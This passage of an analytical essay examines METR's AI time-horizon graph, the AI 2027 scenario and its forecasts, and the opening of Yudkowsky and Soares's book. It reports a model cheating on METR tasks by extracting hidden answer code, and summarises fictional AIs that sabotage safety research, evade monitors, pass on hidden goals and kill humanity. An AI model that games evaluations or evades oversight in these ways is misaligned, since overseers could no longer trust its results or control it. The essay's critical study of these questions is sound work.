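At the 50% horizon, p is one half, so the exponential must equal 1 and the inner bracket must be zero. That gives:

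t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At the 80% horizon, the exponential must equal 1/4, so α − β log₂ t must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Therefore:

t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β) = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β)

For example, in August 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), sets the two figures side by side. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 (2^2.45) times the 80% horizon, so β is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.57. α is β × log₂ 137, or about 4.0. These two numbers determine the whole curve, which predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 94% of five-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

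A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would help only with the tasks where its results were mixed.

The curve also doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient choice. A different formula, in which the success rate falls exponentially with the time humans need, ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

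### How much each point can move

METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve, so their width mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, says he has no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

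That month METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. It also raises GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed.

The next Claude model, Opus 4.6, nearly exhausted METR's tasks. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval that reached 98 hours. In March 2026 METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours according to the newsletter Understanding AI. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. Readers could see the interval by hovering over the model's dot on METR's website, but not in a screenshot of the graph.

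A separate METR note shows that the estimate can behave oddly near the limit of the task suite. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. If it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though it had performed better, because the curve could then drop more steeply. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public would have cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of research tasks on which the model did very well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

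By May 2026 METR was warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Most shared versions of the graph show the dots and the line but omit this warning.

### The misreadings and METR's corrections

METR has published many corrections, mostly in a question-and-answer page and in Kwa's note. The table lists the ones most likely to matter to decision-makers.

| Misreading | METR's correction |
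|---|---|
| The horizon is how long an AI can work alone | It measures the difficulty of a task in human time. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people |
| It applies to all intellectual work | The tasks are mostly software. Using the same method, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen |
| A horizon of eight hours means AI can do any job | Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score |
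| People can hand over any task shorter than the horizon | Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time |
| Solving 1,000 one-hour problems is a 1,000-hour task | Work that splits into separate pieces counts as many short tasks |
| Doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work AI can automate | People may have to step in half as often but spend longer each time, because the failures are more complex |

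These mistakes are easy to find in print. Zero Shot Press's online book *The Autonomous Frontier* first defines the horizon correctly in terms of human time, but then describes METR's question as "How long can the model keep working on its own?" *The scariest chart in AI*, from the newsletter Natural20, told readers that Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks that take experts more than five hours, though its predicted chance of success on such a task was below one half. GPT-5's fitted curve reaches 98% success only for tasks that take people about a minute, and even that is guesswork, since METR says it would need far more tasks to measure such high reliability.

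Sympathetic accounts drop qualifications too. The summary of *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with a METR researcher, says that AI models have a 50% chance of completing "a task that would take an expert human an hour", without limiting this to software. The limit matters because METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two hours on its software suite, while Kwa put the same model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the AI critic Gary Marcus grants that the original paper never claimed to cover tasks in general, but objects that none of the social media posts he saw considered that the result might not extend beyond software.

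METR's own staff have complained about this. Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark Derek Thompson repeats in his essay on myths about the graph. Kwa told the magazine, for its February 2026 article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, that the caveats get stripped out. He writes in his note that many people "overstate the precision of our time horizon measurements" and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

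Some of the confusion probably comes from the name "time horizon", which a reader who knows nothing else will take to mean how long an AI can work alone. The less catchy Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, avoids this confusion because it combines many benchmarks into one score with no everyday unit. But a minister can't interpret that score without seeing other models' scores.

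### From newsletters to the Senate

Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* recommends the graph to a "busy and overworked policymaker" as arguably the one indicator to follow, and says it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments. Nguyen and Fithian credit the graph with helping to prompt calls to slow AI down, including from Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The New York Times compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. AI 2027 also used the graph to date its scenario.

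AI companies also take the measure seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic have given METR access to new models for testing, and in November 2026 OpenAI used METR's original suite as a comparison for its agents' performance on employees' real work. The evidence about investors is weaker. Nguyen and Fithian write that the graph has "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future returns, but they give no example of an investment that depended on it. Such a link would be hard to establish because investors also see revenue figures and use the products.

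Even when read correctly, the graph supports only part of the argument for AI risk, mainly Carlsmith's first premise, that powerful systems will become possible and affordable. A rising horizon is a reason to expect more capable planners, but it gives no information about their goals or about whether people could stop a misaligned one. Bengio and Sanders may have good reasons to want a slowdown, but they need other premises to argue for one from the graph, since an optimist can use the same graph to argue for building faster.

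### Tidy tasks and missing experts

Many critics think the tasks are too neat. In the original study, METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. The figure covers only models released before April 2025, but METR accepts the general point. METR later found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their output as a whole than when a program checks it.

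*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on real work from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure those long horizons. Naam relied on estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

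The comparison is less dramatic at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on real work. METR's latest estimates for leading models are about a working week, perhaps 10 to 20 times as long. The real tasks also differ from METR's in subject and in how success is judged, so messiness may not explain the whole difference. But an official who took "a week" to describe what AI does in an ordinary office would be badly wrong. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

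Time horizons can also lead readers to underestimate AI agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, describes agents that had done better by February 2026 than a naive reading of their horizons would have suggested. METR's contractors know less about each task than someone who works on the project every day, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee might finish it much sooner.

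Another criticism is that METR often has no measured human time for a task. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its 228-task suite that take eight hours or more. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole suite have no valid human times. For these tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate. When it compared such estimates with measured times, 80% were within a factor of four of the measured time, so a task listed at eight hours could take two.

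These errors don't simply cancel out. The longest tasks on a noisy list tend to be ones that somebody overestimated. One of METR's calculations suggests that correcting for this would shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0 to 60%. But METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted those failures as evidence that the tasks take longer, which raised the horizons by 28–47%.

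In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian question the logistic model's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that take a person longer are hardly any harder for an AI. A modest improvement can therefore raise an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. The two gains look identical on the graph because both are tenfold increases.

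The new curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, mostly for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. But each statistical model also gives every AI a general ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, the new model's scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So the graph may track the general ability of AI systems on these tasks quite well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian assume for their analysis that the tasks represent real work, so their result doesn't answer the objections from Naam and Transformer.

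### Does the slope rescue the graph?

Kwa's defence is that METR mainly wanted to know how fast horizons grow and when they would reach a month of work (167 hours), not the exact horizon of any single model. Whether GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds makes little difference to either answer, because the horizons range over several orders of magnitude.

The arithmetic supports him as long as the errors are similar for old and new models. ErnestScribbler finds that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would make every horizon on the graph 2.3 times too long. Correcting it would lower the whole line without changing its slope, so the line would cross any threshold log₂ 2.3, or 1.2, doublings later. If horizons double every seven months, that is a delay of just over eight months. ErnestScribbler also recalculated the doubling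 time under several assumptions about the human times, and it never changed by more than 10%.

A mistake about the slope has larger effects. Going from 5 hours to 167 hours requires about five doublings, which would take 35 months at seven months per doubling but only 18 months at 3.6. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days with the original tasks to 131 days with the larger suite, partly because the tasks changed.

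The missing human times could also distort the slope of the trend line. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, notes that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. Only recent models can do those tasks, so overestimating their length would inflate the newest models' time horizons and exaggerate the acceleration. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, which can't be checked with the public data. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and true growth would be faster than the graph shows.

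The defence therefore works well for the claim that horizons have grown exponentially, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute either, but less well for predicting when they will reach a given length. In his note, Kwa still stood by 2030 as the date for a one-month horizon, based on a doubling every six or seven months. If the leading models reached a horizon of one working week in late 2026 and the recent pace continues, two more doublings would take them to one month by about the middle of 2027.

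### The November 2026 update

During 2026 the models became too capable for METR's test to measure well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the 228-task suite "nearly saturated". In June METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The same month METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, and therefore on METR's judgement of what counted as success.

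On 20 November, METR published a new task suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if they doubled every seven months.

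The models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for research because a researcher has to choose which question to pursue, and no program can immediately check that choice. Developers can train a model on a million coding problems by rewarding correct answers, but they can't do the same for good research directions. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain hard to establish.

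But the models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The summary of Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. That is hard to reconcile with METR's rating, and it leaves out the year's progress.

The title of METR's new report, the part people are most likely to repeat, says that capabilities are improving rapidly but also warns that they "are getting harder to measure". The results on judgement give journalists a second finding to report alongside the rising line, and a finding is harder to leave out than a footnote. Both news accounts mention the weakness in judgement in their headlines. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests.

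Other misreadings persisted. Faisal's headline says AI can now finish "a week's worth of human work", without specifying the kinds of task or the success rate. Newsroom America describes the method and the growth in task length without mentioning the 50% threshold, so its readers could reasonably conclude that models usually succeed at tasks of the reported length. Both outlets also say the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the figure METR announced in March 2025 was seven. Readers who believe this will think the pace has barely changed, when METR's estimate of the doubling time has roughly halved.

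Two news stories are a small sample, and neither shows what its readers understood. METR could find out by showing legislative staff the graph and asking them how often a model with a one-week horizon completes a one-week task, and whether the answer applies to their own work. It could also test a version with "half the time, on software tasks" printed beside the line.

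## AI 2027: a forecast told as a story

METR's graph ends at the newest model, so readers have to imagine what comes next. *AI 2027*, a website published in April 2025 by a small team called the AI Futures Project, narrates the next few years of AI month by month. It has two endings, and in one of them almost everyone dies. The team presents it as a forecast and published technical supplements to support it.

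Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In 2021 he had written a rougher scenario that correctly predicted American controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His main co-authors were Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, helped part-time. The blogger Scott Alexander, who describes the team in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

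### What happens in the story

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up AI research. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain develops a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast and is cheap enough to run in huge numbers. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

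The systems also become misaligned. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Someone quits and leaks a memo to The New York Times. A committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

In the "race" ending, the company continues developing its AI. The AI gains control of the economy and the government, builds enough robots to survive without people, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design that works. Humanity survives, though a few people may hold most of the power.

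### Why they wrote a story

Lifland explained the choice in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He said people often talked about an AI takeover without working out how it would happen, and a concrete scenario gives critics something specific to dispute. He also said a story feels more real than an abstract argument, and readers are more likely to finish it. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

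The authors knew that a specific prediction is less likely to come true than a vague one. But Lifland argues, with good reason, that a story with no unlikely events would be unrealistic too. Suppose that something startling has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, even though the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%.

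The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. They added the hopeful ending partly so that readers wouldn't think them more certain of disaster than they were. They also tried to write an ending in which the world slowed down for long enough to solve alignment with confidence, but couldn't make the politics believable. The hopeful ending therefore depends on luck, because a few months of extra work happen to be enough. Readers could easily conclude that a short pause would solve the problem, which the team doesn't believe.

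### The year in the title

When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after that date. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031. The team kept 2027 because they still considered it one of the most likely years.

These statements are compatible. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and spread most of the rest over the following decades. The most likely year (the mode) is then 2027, but the median could easily be 2031. People who see only the title have no reason to suspect that the two differ.

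AI 2027 stated its uncertainty from the start. The introduction calls the story one of many possible futures, and a boxed note says the leap in 2027 from a good research engineer to an AI better than all humans could happen about five times faster or slower. But the authors added the explanation of modes and medians to the introduction only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team had expected.

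### How the date depends on one parameter

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote the supplement on timing, *Timelines Forecast*, with the forecasting company FutureSearch. The supplement's simpler method extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI reaches a horizon long enough for a superhuman coder. It uses the 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes for the best model in March 2025, and assumes the next doubling would take 4.5 months.

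The forecasters then had to judge two questions they could not answer from the data. The first was how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic's median estimate was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. The second was whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take as long as the last, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time, and a 10% chance that they would slow down.

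If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, then n doublings take:

T × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

At 167 working hours a month, 1.5 months is about 250 hours, which is 1,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or about 10 doublings. Ten years is about 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, AI reaches Jurkovic's 1.5-month threshold after 10 × 4.5 = 45 months, in December 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches it after 45 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 29 months, in August 2027. The table gives dates for other assumptions.

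| Reduction in time per doubling | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | December 2028 | April 2031 | Never |
| 5% | March 2028 | June 2029 | September 2032 |
| 10% | August 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 15% | March 2027 | July 2027 | September 2027 |

The full model adds about four months to make the coder fast and cheap, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and speeds up progress as AI starts to help with research. It runs many simulations with different inputs to produce a range of dates. The forecasters also used a second method, which starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds the estimated time to overcome the remaining obstacles, such as working without clear feedback. After the forecasters adjusted for factors outside both models, their median dates for a superhuman coder were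 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

In the story, the coder arrives in March 2027, and readers can't see that a modest change in one assumption could have put it years later. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa makes the same complaint about the team's later model. That model forecasts the first "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Changing the assumption about how much easier each doubling gets can move the date from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to guide the choice.

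Two arguments support some speeding up. Lifland thinks that an AI that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one minute to five requires many. An AI that beat the best humans at every task would also have an infinite horizon, which no trend with a constant doubling time can reach. Kwa calls this second argument a good one, but it implies only that the trend must speed up eventually. It doesn't favour 10% over 5% or require the speeding up to begin in 2025.

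### A million visitors and a vice-president

The team counted almost a million visitors to the site in the first few weeks, and 166,000 people watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views. The press covered the scenario immediately. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), published in launch week, fairly describes the site as a "detailed fictional scenario". Lifland says the response was bigger than he expected, at about the 90th percentile of his predictions.

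In May 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read AI 2027. Few technical arguments about AI risk reach a reader that senior. Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might not pause if the United States did. In the race ending, the same worry leads the committee to carry on. Vance's answer doesn't show whether he understood this and still considered China the greater danger, or remembered the story mainly as one about a race.

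### A physicist reads the code

The most thorough criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes on forums as titotal. The physicist was ready to ignore the scenario, but it kept spreading, which led to a reading of the timing supplement and its code.

titotal's main target was the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, wherever it starts. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The simple version above behaves in the same way. Starting at 15 nanoseconds requires 36 more doublings, but they delay Lifland's threshold by only eight months. A forecast that barely responds to such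 an absurd change isn't getting much information from current AI.

titotal also found that a graph on the site, which the authors had shared as their prediction, did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, while the simulations used 10%. In the table above, that difference moves the date by five to nine months. Finally, titotal drew six curves that could each be defended as fitting METR's data. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

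Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding mistakes and agreed that the graph was misleading, but didn't replace it on the main site until December. They defended using judgement where data are lacking, and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique would not change their median much, then edited the reply to say that it might. According to a note on the site in July, changes to the forecast had pushed the median back by a year and a half. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

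titotal was largely right about the model, but a weak argument for 2027 is not evidence for a later date. The greater problem is what readers were likely to assume about the model's role. A supplement full of simulations looks like the source of the story's dates. Lifland told AXRP that the team did the timing forecast fairly late, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The supplement mostly explained the authors' reasoning, and the plot stayed where it was.

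### Why detail is convincing

Few visitors can have checked the code, so the story itself persuaded most of them. Detail can make a story seem more probable than it is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Asked which was more probable, 85% of respondents chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

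Another of their experiments is closer to AI 2027. At a 1982 conference on forecasting, they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, even though most of the participants were professional analysts. The invasion made the story less probable but easier to imagine, because it supplied a reason for the break.

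Throughout AI 2027, earlier events explain later ones. The theft of the model explains the race with China, and the race explains why the committee ignores the warnings. Each link makes the next event feel more natural, but every added detail lowers the probability that the whole story comes true. According to Lifland, the authors gave perhaps a 10–20% chance that AIs would end up with the particular goals in the story. Many of them put the chance that such AIs would kill everyone at close to 50%, though Lifland's own figure is now lower. Multiplying 15% by 50% gives a 7.5% chance of both, and including the date, the theft and the leaked memo would lower it further.

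The exact story in AI 2027 is unlikely, as its authors would agree, but that does not make the general danger unlikely. For example, an AI could take over without China stealing anything. But readers have to work out for themselves which events the argument needs and which are only narrative detail. Carlsmith does this for his readers by listing his premises.

It isn't known how much AI 2027 misled people in this way. The experiments used a sentence or two instead of a long narrative, and people make the mistake less often when they are asked to count cases rather than judge a probability.

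### Later, then sooner

The team's forecasts initially moved later. In December 2025, its new *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had. A large part of the change came from the team expecting AI to help less before it could do all the coding. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75%.

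During 2026 the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward by more than a year, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The milestones in the table also change, which makes the revisions hard to follow.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | 2028 | 2031 |
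| January 2026 | Human-level AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

By August the AI 2027 team had accepted much of the case against its original method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. The team began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and also looked at revenue.

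Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the sharpest change on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

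Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the story. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, the probability of such an early speedup had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

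They then discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the new estimate. In the rest, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Discarding simulations this way is reasonable if the model was sound and the world took a path that was rare in its simulations. But the remaining simulations may be a poor guide if the model was wrong in some deeper way, and the authors could not establish why it had failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, however, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on the model alone.

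It depends heavily on METR's rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the figure were 1.3 and the share were still 80%, AI would have sped up progress only about 1.2-fold.

Some critics cite data from inside AI companies that lag behind such projections. Naam reports a 33-fold gap between extrapolated time horizons and real work at OpenAI, at the same 80% reliability that the AI 2027 model uses. That gap is about five doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, correcting for the gap delays the superhuman coder by 23 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the correction delays Lifland's date by only three months.

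Lifland had already allowed for much of this gap. He thought a horizon of six months on real work would be enough, but raised it to 10 years for METR's tasks and human testers, a factor of 20. Naam's figures are therefore a serious problem for the forecast only if the doublings don't speed up. They are also less directly relevant to the November update, which rests mainly on the pace of research at one company.

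Opinion has since generally moved towards AI 2027's forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though it also devotes a section to the many sceptics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people, including superforecasters and AI experts, had expected slower progress than occurred. AI 2027, by contrast, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred.

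### Did the revisions reach readers?

News of the revised forecast reached some readers in a distorted form. When the medians moved later, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this article and others contained substantial errors. Journalists had also attributed Lifland's forecasts to Kokotajlo because the new model's front page displayed Lifland's numbers, although a label beside the graphs identified whose they were.

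The correction probably reached fewer people than the mistakes did. AI Futures Project's list of blog posts showed 65 likes for the correction and 188 for the December model. Likes are a poor measure of readership, but neither count is evidence of an audience close to the original million.

Even people looking for the latest forecast could get an old one. AXRP released its interview with Lifland in August 2026, but he had recorded it before the April update, so listeners heard the winter forecast, which had later dates. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, less than six weeks before the team moved its forecast dates earlier again.

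Someone who read AI 2027 in April 2025, took the title literally and heard nothing more would now hold roughly the authors' current view, and would be closer to it than someone who followed the news until January 2026 and then stopped.

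## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a theory rewritten as a popular book

Readers of AI 2027 get a story first and can look up the reasoning afterwards. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) arranges a much older argument in a similar way, as a short book with a free online supplement for readers who want more. It was published on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000. He originally meant to build a superintelligence but came to believe that it would kill everyone.

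Yudkowsky made most of his case on blogs and mailing lists, at great length. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would overtake people. The volume that collects their debate is more than 700 pages long, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is 233.

### Cutting the argument down

*Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares's announcement of May 2025, describes a book of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. Soares wrote that many people were alarmed about AI but worried about sounding alarmist, and that he and Yudkowsky wanted to bring the subject into the mainstream. Someone who had helped with the text commented that Soares and his colleagues had spent a year "relentlessly paring and grinding" it. They wanted readers to understand the argument and also to feel that their neighbours and political leaders could understand it. The second aim matters because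 a legislator who accepts an argument may still do nothing if voters seem unlikely to understand it.

Many of the objections and their answers appear in an online supplement instead of the book. MIRI describes the supplement as answers to common questions, along with background and details that "weren't essential to the book". Much of the dispute about the book is over whether this material was essential.

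The first of the book's three parts explains why a superintelligence would be dangerous, often through parables. In one, gods play a game, each sponsoring a family of species. The god of the apes predicts that its animals will walk on the Moon. The god of the redwoods objects that nothing in an ape's metabolism produces rocket fuel, so apes will stay on the ground however hard they think.

The second part is a story about an AI called Sable. A company runs Sable on all its chips for sixteen hours to work on hard math problems. Sable begins to think in ways its monitors can't follow, and it finds a way to pass its new goals on to the version the company releases. Copies of Sable steal money and computing power and release a virus that causes cancer. People give it more computing power, hoping it will find cures. Eventually it makes itself superintelligent, and humanity dies.

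The third part calls for an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI. The treaty would ban publishing research into more efficient AI, and owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Member countries would have to be willing to bomb data centres that broke the rules.

### You don't get what you train for

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares put most of their effort into the claim that an AI will end up with goals its developers did not intend. This claim is older than the book, so comparing its versions shows how the argument changed.

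In his early writing, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand, and argued that nobody knew how to write down everything people value. An AI might care about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. He called this problem the fragility of value. Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, quotes his explanation that the book makes little use of this argument because today's methods are too crude to bring an AI's goals that close to human values.

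The book's version is about training. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies on reasoning that goes roughly like this:

1. Training rewards behaviour, so it strengthens whatever drives happen to produce that behaviour.
2. Many different drives can produce the same behaviour in the situations that training covers.
3. A more capable AI will have options that it never had in training, and there the same drives may lead it somewhere else.
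4. Therefore good behaviour in training doesn't show that the AI has the drives its developers wanted.

Human evolution is the main example. The taste that now draws people to junk food once led them to eat well, and sex reliably led to children until people invented birth control.

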